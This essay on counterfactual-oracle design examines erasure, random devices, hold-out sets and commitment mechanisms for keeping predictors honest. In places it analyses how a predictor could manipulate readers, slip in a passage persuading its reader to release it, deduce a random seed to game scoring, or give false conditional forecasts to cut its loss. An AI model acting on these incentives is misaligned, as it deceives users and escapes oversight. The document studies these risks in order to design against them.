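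However, the scorer needs to know the reaction function. Suppose it uses 0.6 for the effect of the forecast when the true value is 0.5. It then calculates B − p/7 instead of B, and the predictor's loss becomes

(p − B + p/7)² = (8p/7 − B)².

Since B averages 6, the predictor's best answer is 5.25. The predictor also has an incentive to influence the result again, because its answer affects the figure that answer will be compared with. The graph contains no path from the answer to that figure, but the scorer's mistake has created one.

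Everitt and colleagues stress that a graph is accurate only if its causal relationships are right. For an actual training procedure, they refer to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), which describes random erasure as cutting one of two arrows. The procedure cuts the arrow into the reward when people read the answer, and the arrow from the answer to the world when the system scores it. People never get to read the scored answers, but nobody has to know how strongly readers react.

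### Holtman's planning world

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) proposes an oracle that shows its answers on a screen but chooses them as if the screen were always blank. It uses two models. The first, the learning world, represents the oracle's real surroundings. A learning system uses the record of what the screen has shown and what happened next to estimate how the world responds to each display. The second model, the planning world, uses these estimates but assumes that people always see a blank screen. The oracle finds the answer that best describes the outcome in the planning world and shows it on the real screen.

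In the company example, the oracle should calculate that a blank screen leads to a profit of 6, so it displays 6. As with real erasure, it has no incentive to manipulate its readers.

Holtman himself identifies the main difficulty, which is that the real screen is never blank, so the record contains no examples of the situation that the oracle needs to predict. Suppose the record shows that public forecasts of 5, 6 and 7 lead to average profits of 7.2, 7.8 and 8.4. A learning system could fit these figures perfectly with 4.2 + 0.6p, where p is the public forecast. If it treated a blank screen as a forecast of zero, it would predict a profit of 4.2. Nothing in the record would reveal the mistake, but blanking the real screen a few times would.

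Holtman regards the random erasures in the original design as a kind of exploration that supplies the missing examples. He suggests that the examples could instead come from occasions when people asked a different question and the answer told them nothing about the present one. For example, a screen that shows next year's rent may be as good as a blank one for predicting profits.

This could work well if people choose their questions for reasons unrelated to the answers. But suppose the owner asks about profit only when business looks bad. The years in which she asked about rent will be better than average, and a learning system that relies on them will predict profits that are too high. It will have conditioned on her not asking about profit, when it needed to intervene on what she sees.

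Both designs avoid real erasures but need a correct causal model, which may be hard to get. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose asking a predictor what would happen after each possible answer, and they call the accurate evaluation of such counterfactuals an open problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke's warning about a second predictor also applies to Holtman's design. If the people in the planning world respond to a blank screen by consulting another oracle, the answer will describe a world in which they have read that oracle's forecast.

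### Which facts to hold fixed

Even with a causal model, someone must decide what stays the same when the reading changes. Holtman illustrates his method with a game in which a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. In the altered game, the red die has a six on every side. He says the altered game has the higher score with probability 5/6, which is correct only if the green die lands the same way in both games.

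This is correct if the green die shows the same number in both games, because the player then wins the altered game unless the original red die shows a six. If the player throws the green die again for the altered game, the probability falls to 20/27, or about 0.74. Both calculations describe the altered game correctly and differ only in whether the green die keeps its number from the original game.

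*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls the requirement to keep hidden background factors the same the "same-world constraint". The constraint makes no difference to a forecast of average profit, just as the average score in the altered game is 9.5 whether or not the player throws the green die again. It does matter when a scorer uses this year's actual profit to calculate what this year's profit would have been if the forecast had gone unread.

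Even then, it may be unclear what the background factors are. The two accounts of the failing banks fit the same data but assume different hidden types of bank. *Understanding Agent Incentives* reports that the statistician Philip Dawid criticised the usual models on these grounds in 2002. Those models require the modeller to specify exactly how each effect follows from its causes, even if nobody knows this, and the choice can alter the answer to a counterfactual question. Dawid preferred to answer such questions with a suitable probabilistic model.

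The company's profit also depends on why nobody reads the forecast. A power cut would stop the company's machines as well. If the owner had lost interest in her business, the company would probably have other problems. A law against publishing forecasts would change what investors expected long before the year began.

Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, approach causal questions through explicit decisions. According to *Understanding Agent Incentives*, they objected that the meaning of an intervention is sometimes unclear, as when the intervention changes a person's sex, and wanted the model to include the decisions that could bring the change about. For a forecast, this means saying who or what prevents people from reading it, which with random erasure is the random device. If the device's draw is connected with the company's fortunes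 only through its effect on whether the forecast is read, conditioning on the erasure and intervening to cause it give the same forecast.

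## Why the disuse should be decided at random

Suppose the city office uses a random electronic device to erase some of its flood forecasts. After the predictor has fixed its answer, the device erases the file with probability 0.01, whatever the weather. Accidents still happen as before, so a forecast that the device doesn't erase still goes unread with probability 0.5 if a flood is coming and 0.001 otherwise.

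Let E be the event that the coin orders erasure and U, as before, the event that nobody reads the forecast. The probability of U is now 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505 in a flood week and about 0.011 in any other week, so

P(D | U) = (0.02 × 0.505) / (0.02 × 0.505 + 0.98 × 0.011) ≈ 0.48.

The figure has fallen from 0.91 because the coin gives many unread forecasts an innocent explanation. But power cuts in flood weeks still account for nearly half of them. Even a coin that erased every second forecast would leave P(D | U) at about 0.03. Conditioning on the coin's order instead gives

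P(D | E) = 0.02 = P(D | do(U)).

The scorer should therefore reward the predictor only when the forecast was erased because of the coin flip. If a forecast went unread for any other reason, the scorer should treat it as if people had read it.

The same result holds when reading does change the outcome, as it does for the company. Let W stand for everything else that affects the outcome F, such as the year's luck, and write F = f(r, W), where r records whether people read the forecast. Then

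P(F = x | E) = P(f(unread, W) = x | E) = P(f(unread, W) = x) = P(F = x | do(unread)).

The first step holds because erasure guarantees that nobody reads the forecast, the second because the coin is independent of W, and the last by the definition of an intervention.

Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, represents interventions in much the same way. To predict what happens if somebody forces the needle of a barometer, for example, he adds a variable to the causal graph as another cause of the reading. This variable is either idle, so that the usual causes determine the reading, or it fixes the reading itself. Ordinary conditioning on the variable then gives the effect of the intervention, whatever probability the intervention had beforehand. Pearl thought it cumbersome to draw such a variable for every conceivable action, but a forecaster needs only one, and the coin is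 a physical version of it.

Glymour and Meek's *Conditioning and Intervening* traces much of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory to the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* argues that, in general, probabilities after an intervention are conditional probabilities of a certain kind. A predictor with no concept of intervention can therefore still give the flood office the right answer, as long as it conditions on the coin's order.

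Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, explains that observations of treatments that arose naturally can be used to predict the results of imposed ones, or the reverse, only if the outcome has the same distribution given the treatment in both cases. He warns that this condition is often hard to justify. It is plainly false of forecasts that go unread by accident, but the coin toss makes it true of the forecasts it erases. Dawid also objects to calling such distributions "counterfactual", since they apply to a new case and contradict no known fact, and calls them "hypothetical" instead. "Hypothetical" describes the counterfactual oracle well, because when it fixes its answer nobody yet knows whether anyone will read it.

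### When an independent coin is still evidence

An agent can learn something about an outcome from a coin even if it believes that the coin has no causal connection with the outcome. Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices* that this can happen if the agent has "exotic evidence", evidence about something further down the chain of causes. Suppose the owner publishes a forecast in January and the share price jumps. In June, a predictor that has seen the jump forecasts the year's profit on the assumption that the January forecast was erased. It then has to attribute the jump to the company itself, so it will answer more than 6. Fixing the answer before the draw prevents this, because nothing that depends on the draw has happened yet.

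Uncertainty about the odds has a similar effect. *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, an essay that credits the point to Stern, describes an agent who gives equal credence to two hypotheses. An intervention and an outcome each have probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second, and they are independent under both. But the intervention is evidence for the first hypothesis, so conditioning on it raises the probability of the outcome from 0.5 to 0.82.

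A flood office could easily create this problem with good intentions. Suppose one week in ten is stormy, with a flood probability of 0.11, and the other weeks have a flood probability of 0.01. Officials don't want to lose forecasts in stormy weeks, so they set the probability of disuse to 1 in 1,000 for those weeks and leave it at 1 in 100 for the rest. If the predictor cannot tell which kind of week it is, assuming disuse makes a calm week more likely, and the probability of a flood falls from 0.02 overall to a P(D | E) of about 0.011. The officials can vary the odds safely only by using information that the predictor also has, so it is simpler to keep the odds constant.

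### Supposing a draw that did not happen

The counterfactual oracle learns from real erasures. Hubinger and colleagues consider an easier use of the same idea, in which people ask a predictive model, such as a large language model, to predict as if the erasure had happened.

People seldom ignore a powerful predictive model, so a model asked to predict a world where nobody ever looks at its output would infer some strange explanation. One candidate is that a deceptive AI system has already taken control. A proposed alternative is to condition on people having committed to ignoring the output if a true random number generator, such as a quantum device, produces a certain number, and on the generator producing that number. If the model has evidence that people really do make such commitments, the supposed world is not especially odd, and no deceptive system can steer a truly random number.

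But the model conditions only on an observation of the number, which could be a fake. Somebody might have broken into the generator, or tricked its owners into thinking that it was random. Hubinger and colleagues give no figures, but Bayes' theorem shows how much depends on the odds. Let t be the probability that somebody has rigged the device to order erasure, and q the probability that an honest device does so. Then

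P(rigged | erasure) = t / (t + (1 − t) × q).

If t is 1 in 10,000, a reported draw of 1 in a million is about 99% likely to be a fake, while a reported draw of 1 in 100 is only about 1% likely to be one. When q equals t, a fake is about as likely as an honest draw. The relevant t is the model's own estimate, which may be far from the truth.

The effect on the forecast can be large. Suppose that anyone able to rig the device would also have emptied the company's accounts, leaving a profit of zero. Conditioning on a 1-in-100 draw then gives a forecast of 5.94, which is close to 6, but conditioning on a 1-in-a-million draw gives 0.06. The same problem can arise with several draws in a row. The chance that three independent 1-in-100 draws all result in erasure is one in a million, so if a single intruder could rig all three, the model should again assign a high probability to tampering.

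Hubinger and colleagues worry that a very improbable draw would suggest a simulation, since somebody running one could set the number. People in the predicted world who saw such a draw would have evidence that they were living in a simulation, and might behave differently. The model could also conclude that its own data came from a simulation, and it would then predict whatever it thought the people running the simulation would do next. They see no condition that rules this out, since anything they could specify might also happen in a simulation. They suggest keeping conditions as probable as possible, which is another reason to prefer a draw of 1 in 100.

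Their more serious objection would apply even if the draw were fully trustworthy. Other predictive models may forecast what the first model would have said and predict that people will read it. The first model's answer would then still affect the world through those forecasts, even though nobody reads it. They conclude that the condition would have to exclude powerful AI systems, and say they are generally pessimistic about conditioning on an output being ignored.

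How damaging this is depends on the question. Hubinger and colleagues mainly want a model to predict the work of human researchers, and that work could be just as useful if it came from a world without powerful AI. The owner of the company does business in an economy that contains such systems, so a forecast for an economy without them would be of little use to her. Real erasures serve her better because the other systems are present in every scored case, and the predictor learns to include their ordinary effects in its forecasts. The predictor also loses reward for unfounded suspicion, for example if it keeps forecasting a looted company after a thousand erasures have all turned out to be honest.

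### What the device has to provide

The draw must be unpredictable when the predictor commits to its answer, independent of everything else that affects the outcome, and safe from influence by the predictor or anyone with an interest in the result.

A pseudo-random generator calculates a long series of numbers from a short starting value, the seed. Its draws are as good as random to anyone who lacks the seed and cannot work it out, and auditors can later repeat the calculation to check that nobody altered a result. But the seed settles every draw in advance, so a leak could reveal the draw before the predictor answers. This matters most if the predictor runs on the same computer.

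A cryptographically secure generator protects against any realistic attempt to deduce the seed from past draws, but not against a predictor with unlimited reasoning ability, which some thought experiments assume. A 1-in-100 draw yields about 0.08 bits of information on average, so about 3,200 draws contain as much information as a 256-bit seed. From a record of that length, such a predictor could in principle deduce the seed and work out when to be accurate.

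A physical source, such as electronic noise or a quantum measurement, has no seed to steal, but the equipment around it may be biased or fail. If the office's device defaulted to "erase" whenever its power failed, storms that cut the power would trigger erasure, and conditioning on the order to erase would again give the figure of 0.48. The office should therefore make the draw as soon as the predictor has fixed its answer, before any storm can interfere.

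The scorer needs similar protection. Suppose it loses power in half of all floods and discards any case without a recorded outcome. Half of the floods will then be missing from the scored cases, and the predictor will learn to answer 0.01, even though the coin was fair.

A public randomness beacon publishes random numbers on a fixed schedule. The office can announce in advance which number it will use and which values will mean erasure, and anyone can check afterwards that it did not draw again. But the office has to trust whoever runs the beacon, who may see the number early or be able to choose it.

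An office that trusts none of these sources completely can combine them. If each of two devices produces a number from 0 to 99, the office can add the numbers, keep the last two digits and erase the forecast when they are 00. The result is fair as long as one of the devices is fair and independent of the other. An intruder who controls one device cannot influence the result unless he can see the other device's number before choosing his own.

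Any of these sources is probably good enough for an ordinary forecaster with no access to the machinery. Hubinger and colleagues insist on true randomness because they are considering systems that might be able to predict or manipulate anything less.

### How often to erase

Every erasure leaves somebody without a forecast. Suppose the office forecasts flood damage, which warnings reduce, for 1,000 districts every week. If it erases each forecast at random with a probability of 1 in 100, it erases about 520 a year, of which about ten fall in flood weeks. Those ten floods are the only ones on which the office can score its predictor, and nobody received a warning about them. Lowering the probability to 1 in 1,000 would allow nine of the ten districts to be warned, but the office could then score its predictor on only about one flood a year.

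Scored cases can be burdensome in other ways. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. If the coin toss means the answer is erased, somebody still has to try the treatment so that the scorer has a result to compare with the forecast.

Medical statisticians have studied this trade-off in detail. A clinical risk score estimates a patient's probability of some harm, and doctors treat the patients with high scores. If the treatment works, fewer of those patients are harmed than their scores predicted. A new score based on their records will underestimate the risk of similar patients, who may go untreated. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding the score from a random group of patients, the hold-out set, and fitting the next score only to them. Doctors treat the patients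 in this group as they would if no score existed.

This is disuse of the first kind in the earlier table, because nobody calculates a score for the held-out patients. It serves the same purpose as erasure. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also explain why a self-consistent score would be a poor substitute. They imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, in a system where a higher score brings more treatment. A score of, say, 30% could be self-consistent, because it would prompt partial treatment that left the risk at 30%, but the doctor needs to know that the risk without treatment is 50%.

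They stress that it isn't enough to use patients who received a score but went untreated. Their doctors had reasons for not treating them, just as the flood office had a reason for leaving its forecasts unread.

To choose the size of the hold-out set, they add up the expected costs for N patients, of whom n are in the set:

cost(n) = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n).

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from n held-out cases. A larger held-out set improves the score for everyone else, but each added case improves it less. Under these conditions, and if a good enough score beats unaided practice, the best size lies between holding out no one and holding out everyone.

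A simple case shows how the best size grows. Suppose k₂(n) = c + a/n, so that the cost of an imperfect score falls in proportion to the number of cases behind it. Let M be the number of held-out cases at which the score is only just as good as having none, which makes M = a/(k₁ − c). Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives

n = √(M × N).

If M is 100, the best hold-out set contains 1,000 of 10,000 patients, or 10,000 of a million, so the best probability of withholding a score falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also derive that the best size grows with the square root of the number of patients, and they advise erring on the side of a larger set. In the example with 10,000 patients, holding out 500 too many does a third as much harm as holding out 500 too few.

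They apply the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assume that doctors refit the score every five years, in a population with about 400,000 pregnancies in each five-year period. On synthetic data designed to resemble the original records, one of their two methods gives a best hold-out set of 10,271 pregnancies, or about 1 in 39, with 8,172 expected cases of pre-eclampsia. The other gives 13,313 pregnancies, with 8,164 expected cases. The expected case counts are nearly the same, so the exact size matters little within this range. These figures are illustrative, since the real learning curve could differ from the synthetic one.

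The formula needs an adjustment before it can be applied to erasure, because it does not account for tampering. As the number of forecasts grows, the best erasure probability under the formula falls towards zero, but the risk that somebody has rigged the device may not fall at all. An office that handles billions of forecasts should therefore keep its erasure probability well above the probability it assigns to tampering, even if fewer erasures would give it enough scored cases.

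Another assumption is that k₁ does not depend on n. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that this assumption may fail if doctors learn how the score behaves and apply what they learned to patients without a score. Readers of forecasts can learn in the same way. Investors who have seen 99 forecasts may be able to guess the hundredth fairly well, so erasing it shows how they behave when one forecast is missing, not how they would behave if forecasts had never existed.

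The choice of who goes without a score matters as much as the number. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare three ways of choosing:

- Drawing individual patients at random gives the most representative set, but withholds a potentially useful score from people who have not agreed to go without it.
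- Drawing whole hospitals or areas at random gives all patients in one place the same care. It also keeps doctors from moving between patients with and without scores. But care then depends on where a patient lives, and a few hospitals may not represent the rest.
- Asking for volunteers respects the patients' choice, but those who volunteer are likely to differ from those who do not, so the new score may be less accurate for the groups that stayed away.

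The third method lacks the independence that made the coin useful. Chislett and colleagues nevertheless think that consent may be ethically necessary. They argue for random selection on the grounds that an inaccurate score can harm the whole population, including people who would have gone untreated because it underestimated their risk. They also think that a hold-out set would be wrong, even with consenting volunteers, if going without a score exposed them to serious harm.

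Random selection also makes it possible to measure how predictions affect outcomes. Chislett and colleagues point out that comparing the held-out patients with the others measures the effect of the score, much as a clinical trial measures the effect of a drug. Similarly, the owner could learn how much publishing a forecast changes profits by comparing average profits after erasure with those after publication.

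Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings it would be unacceptable for even one person to go without a score. In their formula, k₁ is then infinite, so no hold-out set is small enough and everyone gets a worse score. The flood office may be close to this situation in a week when the coin toss has come up for erasure and the river is already rising, because its staff would then have strong reason to open the file.

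## Keeping the promise not to look

Erasure depends on two promises, and the staff break the first if they open the file. That promise is to leave the answer unread whenever the draw requires it, and not to ask that predictor or any other the same question until the outcome is settled.

The second promise is to carry out whatever measurement or research the scorer needs. This adds almost no work for the owner of the company, because her accountants will work out the profit anyway. But for a question like Armstrong and O'Rourke's, about whether a medical treatment works, it means running a trial.

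The more ambitious uses of a counterfactual oracle depend heavily on the second promise, because the predictor has nothing to forecast unless people would do the promised work after an erasure. In *Contest*, Armstrong wanted advice on which of a million research projects to fund. He proposed that the funders commit to a plan for the case where nobody sees the answer: they will pick two teams at random, pay both for a year and compare their results. The predictor can then forecast which team would most consistently beat the others. In one entry, people promise to watch events for a week after an erasure and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves, and the predictor forecasts that message. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for counterfactual oracles all used them to speed up difficult human work in roughly this way.

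### Why people break them

Both promises are worth making before the draw, but people have reason to break them afterward. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) traced the problem to people's expectations about later decisions.

In one of their examples, which the flood office would recognize, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain. It could discourage building by never protecting houses there, but once the houses exist, its best course is to pay for dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build. Another example, closer to the second promise, is about patents. The prospect of a patent encourages research, but once somebody has made the invention, the efficient policy is to refuse the patent and let everyone use the idea.

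Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each decision is the best available when the time comes, given what has already happened and given that policymakers will go on choosing in the same way. A simplified version of their argument fits the predictor. Let a be its answer, let k measure how faithfully people keep their promises, and let V(a, k) be the value of the whole arrangement to them. The predictor anticipates their conduct, so a = A(k). People who choose k after the draw take the answer as given. If their best choice lies between the extremes, it satisfies

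∂V/∂k = 0.

People who could bind themselves beforehand would choose k so that

∂V/∂k + (∂V/∂a) × A′(k) = 0.

The additional term is the effect of their later conduct on the answer, which already exists by the time they act. Kydland and Prescott stress that a policymaker can leave this term out without being short-sighted. She may weigh every future consequence of her decision and still have no reason to consider how expecting it influenced people beforehand.

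### What a broken promise does to the answer

Suppose that people sometimes look at an answer after an erasure, that it then leaks to investors, and that the scorer cannot tell. Let q now be the probability that people keep the first promise. The company earns 6 if they keep it and 4.2 + 0.6o if they don't, where o is the predictor's answer. The self-consistent answer solves

o = 6q + (1 − q)(4.2 + 0.6o),

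which gives

o = (4.2 + 1.8q) / (0.4 + 0.6q).

The answer is 6 at q = 1, about 6.02 at 0.99, 6.41 at 0.8, 7.29 at 0.5 and 10.5 at 0. Occasional breaches therefore distort the answer only slightly, but each further breach distorts it more than the last.

A predictor that takes its own influence into account would predict about 6.17 at q = 0.8, because this minimises its expected quadratic loss. With this lower prediction, a breach raises the profit to 7.90 instead of 8.05. That is closer to the 6 that the company earns without a breach, so the outcome is easier to forecast.

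The predictor's motives suffer more than the figure does. Anyone who looks after an erasure is a reader whom the predictor can influence while its score is still open. The worst case is an answer that persuades its reader to release the predictor. Suppose that such an answer gains g when somebody reads it and loses c in accuracy when nobody does. The predictor prefers it to the honest answer if

(1 − q) × g > q × c.

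At q = 0.99, the gain has to be more than 99 times the loss. That gives some protection when the prediction is a profit figure, because any change makes the figure less accurate. But a long written answer may have room for a persuasive passage that doesn't reduce its accuracy, and then the predictor gains from including it whenever q is below 1.

Detecting the breaches and discarding those cases creates a different problem, because the staff may not look at random even though the forecasts to be erased were drawn at random. If the flood office's staff look at half of the erased forecasts in flood weeks and at hardly any in other weeks, discarding those cases removes half of the floods from the scored cases. The predictor then learns to answer about 0.01, as it did when the scorer lost power.

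The second promise costs more to keep. Suppose the erasure probability is 0.01, the study costs 1,000,000, and the answer is worth 100,000 to the people who read it. Before the draw, a promise to run the study after an erasure has an expected gain of 0.99 × 100,000 = 99,000 and an expected cost of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. With these values, the promise would be worth making at any erasure probability below 1 in 11. After an erasure, however, nobody will read the answer, and only the cost of 1,000,000 remains. The study would also produce a result, but if that result were worth 1,000,000, people would run the study without a promise. Counterfactual mugging, a variant of Newcomb's problem, has the same structure.

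A predictor has no incentive to be accurate if it assigns zero probability to people running the study. If it assigns a positive probability r, its expected reward for every answer is multiplied by r, so the best answer stays the same. Considerable doubt about the second promise therefore doesn't change the predictor's best answer, as long as people drop studies for reasons unrelated to their results.

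In practice they may not. Suppose a treatment has a 30% chance of working, and doctors finish every trial of a treatment that works but abandon half of the trials of treatments that don't. Then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35), or about 46%, of the finished trials are of treatments that work, so the predictor's best answer is 0.46 instead of 0.3.

### Devices for keeping them

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) examines how people make a promise believable by giving up the power to break it. He imagines a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would leave him worse off than walking away, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. This works only if the buyer cannot undo the bet and the seller knows about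 it.

Destroying the answer is the most direct sacrifice of this kind, because nobody can then read it, even in an emergency. But the scorer needs a copy until the outcome is known, which takes a year in the company's case. Destruction also fails if people can produce the answer again. Many computer programs always give the same answer for the same input, so the office would have to lock away the predictor, or the data it used, along with the file.

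A commenter in *Contest* suggested guarding the system with a box that destroys itself if anyone tampers with it after an erasure, leaving the predictor with a default reward. This would protect the remaining copy from anyone determined to read it. But it would lose the score for that case, and another commenter noted that the predictor would have no reason to forecast a successful attack.

If a machine scores the sealed answer automatically, nobody has to open the file to mark it. This suits quantities that a machine can look up, such as a published profit. Administrators with access to the machine can still read the answer, though, and people can also come across its contents indirectly. *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* points out that anyone who later checks the system's code to confirm that it has stopped learning may find manipulative content there.

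With a sealed scorer, people could make a weaker promise, to delay looking at the prediction. One contest entry hides the predictor's probabilities until people have established what happened, then reveals them and calculates the score. Waiting is easier than never looking, and by then reading the prediction cannot change the outcome. It could still change the predictor's reward, so the scorer should give the reward before anyone sees the prediction. This version also relies more on the predictor's indifference to later questions, since people eventually read every prediction.

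A cryptographic commitment is a short code calculated from the answer. A well-made code does not reveal the answer, but anyone who later receives the answer can check that it matches. If the predictor's operators publish the code before the draw, nobody can improve a poor forecast after the outcome is known. This prevents changes to the answer, but anyone who holds the answer can still read it. A careless commitment can also reveal the answer to others. If the answer is a whole percentage, for example, a snooper can calculate the codes for all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to combine the answer with a long random number before calculating the code, but somebody then has to keep that number secret.

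Encryption hides the answer, and a time-lock keeps it hidden for a set period. One kind of time-lock requires a long chain of calculations to recover the answer. Each calculation needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't speed up the work. The designers have to guess how fast the best computer will be. If a chain meant to last a year runs at twice the expected speed, the answer comes out after six months, while investors can still react to it. The lock also cannot adjust to delays, so if the company publishes its accounts late, the answer may appear before the profit is settled.

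If scoring is delayed, an outside custodian can hold the key until the scorer needs it. In Schelling's example, a buyer's agent can't be talked into paying more than $16,000, because his directors have authorised only that much and cannot meet again for several months. Similarly, the flood office could give the key to someone whose instructions its own staff cannot change. It could also divide the key among five custodians so that any three together can open the file, and anyone trying to open it by bribery would have to bribe three people.

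This arrangement protects against a dishonest investor better than against a flood. Schelling points out that a contract with a third party changes nothing if all the interested parties can join the negotiation. When the river is rising, the staff and all five custodians have the same reason to open the file, so they can agree to open it.

Penalties make a breach expensive, as the house buyer's bet does. To deter someone from looking, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed what she gains from the answer. If reading the answer is worth 100,000 and one breach in five is detected, the fine has to exceed 500,000. It is easier to fine someone for failing to run a study than for looking, since everyone can see whether she ran it.

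But the parties can agree to cancel a penalty. Suppose the owner of a clinic deposits 1,200,000 with a bank, which keeps the money if she fails to run a study after an erasure. The study costs 1,000,000, so she would rather run it than lose the deposit. But the bank gets nothing if she runs it, so both are better off if she pays the bank 100,000 to tear up the contract, and the study never happens. Schelling describes the same weakness in the house buyer's bet, because the seller can pay the third party to release the buyer. He suggests betting with many people at once, so that negotiating with them all would cost too much. He also imagines institutions whose business depends on never renegotiating. A clinic might do better to leave the deposit with a research charity that wants the study's results than with a bank.

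Insurance helps when people would keep their promise if they could afford to. A policy that pays for the study after an erasure has an expected cost of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. The owner pays the premium before the draw, when the promise still seems well worth its cost. The insurer should pay the researchers directly, because an owner who receives the cash could keep it and skip the study.

Commenters in *Contest* proposed "erasure insurance" for the first promise. After an erasure, the operators would stop using predictors for as many days as the forecast was meant to cover, and compensate their clients with the insurance money. This reduces the loss, but an owner who receives 100,000 for her missing forecast can still gain by reading it. If the payment is worth more than the forecast, she also has a reason to tamper with the random device. Money may also be poor compensation for some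 losses, such as those of a district that received no flood warning.

Reputation requires no setup. Schelling notes that an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private citizen can, because it has to protect its reputation in later cases. In the study example, each question brings an expected net gain of 89,000. If dropping one study would permanently destroy the predictor's trust, an owner who expects to ask at least 12 more questions is better off paying the 1,000,000, ignoring interest. She doesn't have this incentive if she is about to retire the predictor.

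Schelling adds that a pledge of reputation fails if the outcome is secret or cannot be observed, so reputation is much better suited to the second promise. If the office uses a public randomness beacon, everyone can tell that a study is due and notice if it doesn't appear, but no missing study would reveal that someone had quietly read an erased forecast.

### Kept promises and believed promises

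The predictor fixes its answer before the draw, so nothing people do afterwards can change it. If the predictor is certain that nobody will look, it answers 6 even if the owner intends to look, and she will then read an honest forecast. A single unexpected breach does not harm the answer, which makes the temptation to look hard to resist. But an owner who would never look gets an answer of 6.41 if her predictor gives her only an 80% chance of keeping her word.

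Real erasures eventually correct both mistakes. If the owner keeps her word, a predictor that answers 6.41 loses about 0.17 more per erasure than it would by answering 6. If her breaches regularly reach investors, the scorer will record profits near 7.8 and the predictor will learn to raise its answers. Correction is slow when erasures are rare. An owner who asks one question a week, with an erasure probability of 0.01, sees about one erasure every two years. A small network like the one in the company experiment learns only from the record, so the owner's actual conduct matters and her promise does not.

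With a more capable predictor, people might try to fake their commitment. Schelling argues that the truth is usually easier to prove than a falsehood, so the best way to convince somebody is often to make the claim true. The house buyer does this by placing his bet. The predictor would need to see the contracts, the custodians' instructions and the record of past studies, and have reason to think they are genuine. If the predictor doesn't know about a commitment, people give up their freedom to look without improving the answer.

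In another contest entry, a predictor ranks a million experiments by how much people would learn from them. A program picks three at random, people run those three, and the score depends on whether the predictor ranked them in the same order as a panel of experts. The entry suggests that people could run the three experiments before switching the predictor on, in case it wouldn't believe that they would run them later.

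The same method would work for medical trials. People with questions about 100 treatments could pick one at random, run its trial, then ask the predictor about all 100 and score only its answer about the treatment tested. The average cost is still 10,000 per question, but they pay it before asking, so breaking the promise no longer saves them money. The trial is also over by then, so nobody can change its result by reading the answer. The drawback is that a predictor that finds out which trial was run can be accurate about that treatment and careless about the other 99. The method also can't be used for questions about next year's profit, because nobody can measure that in advance.

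### A promise that nobody made

People might also hope to rely on a promise they would have been willing to make. Hubinger and colleagues propose asking a predictive model to suppose that a random device has ordered people to ignore the model's answer. They want the model to know that people made such a commitment, "or at least were willing to do so".

In their proposal, the commitment is meant to make the supposed world ordinary, and good evidence of willingness to commit may do this nearly as well as a signed promise. But willingness to make a promise is weak evidence of willingness to keep it. Kydland and Prescott identified this difficulty, which arises even if everyone is sincere. A model that has learned how people behave might predict that one in five erased answers will be read, which would be a reason for it to answer 6.41.

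*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* considers people who keep such promises as a general policy. Its example is a blackmailer who predicts behaviour almost perfectly and threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless his victim pays $100. He loses a little by making the threat, so he makes it only if he predicts that she will pay. She would do well to commit to refusing before he approaches her. The essay suggests a "generalized precommitment", under which a person acts in all such situations the way she would have wanted to commit to in advance.

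Someone who really followed this policy would leave erased answers unread and pay for the studies without signing anything. The blackmailer predicts well enough to recognise such a person. An ordinary predictor has to judge from her record, and adopting the policy is itself a promise she may regret when she gets the bill for 1,000,000.

If a predictor earns its reward only after real erasures, people must actually run the trials they say they would run, because an answer can be scored only against a real result. Holtman's oracle needs no promise not to look, because its erasures happen only in the planning world, where the designers have specified that the screen is blank. But if the question is whether a treatment works, the planning world must also contain a trial, and the oracle's prediction of the result is only as good as what it has learned from real trials.

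## Decision markets and forecasts about actions not taken

Forecasts about medical treatments are harder to reward if doctors will use them to choose between the treatments. A predictor can say how likely each treatment is to succeed, but the patient receives only one, so nobody learns whether the other forecasts were right. The conditional forecasts in Boeken and colleagues' epidemic example have the same problem.

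Researchers have studied this problem mostly in connection with decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. In an ordinary prediction market, traders take turns revising a public forecast, and each earns money according to how much his revision improved its accuracy. A decision market is a group of such markets, one for each action the decision maker could take. She compares the final forecasts and picks an action. In Hanson's version, the market for that action pays its traders once the outcome is known, and the other markets are void.

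### Why honest forecasts lose

Suppose that action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.1. A single predictor forecasts both, the decision maker always takes the action with the higher forecast, and the predictor's loss is the squared error of its forecast for that action. If the predictor reports honestly, the decision maker takes A, and the predictor's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the decision maker takes B, and the predictor's expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

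The lie lowers her chance of success by 50 percentage points. She will not be able to detect it from the record, because B succeeds one time in ten, as the predictor said, and she never tries A.

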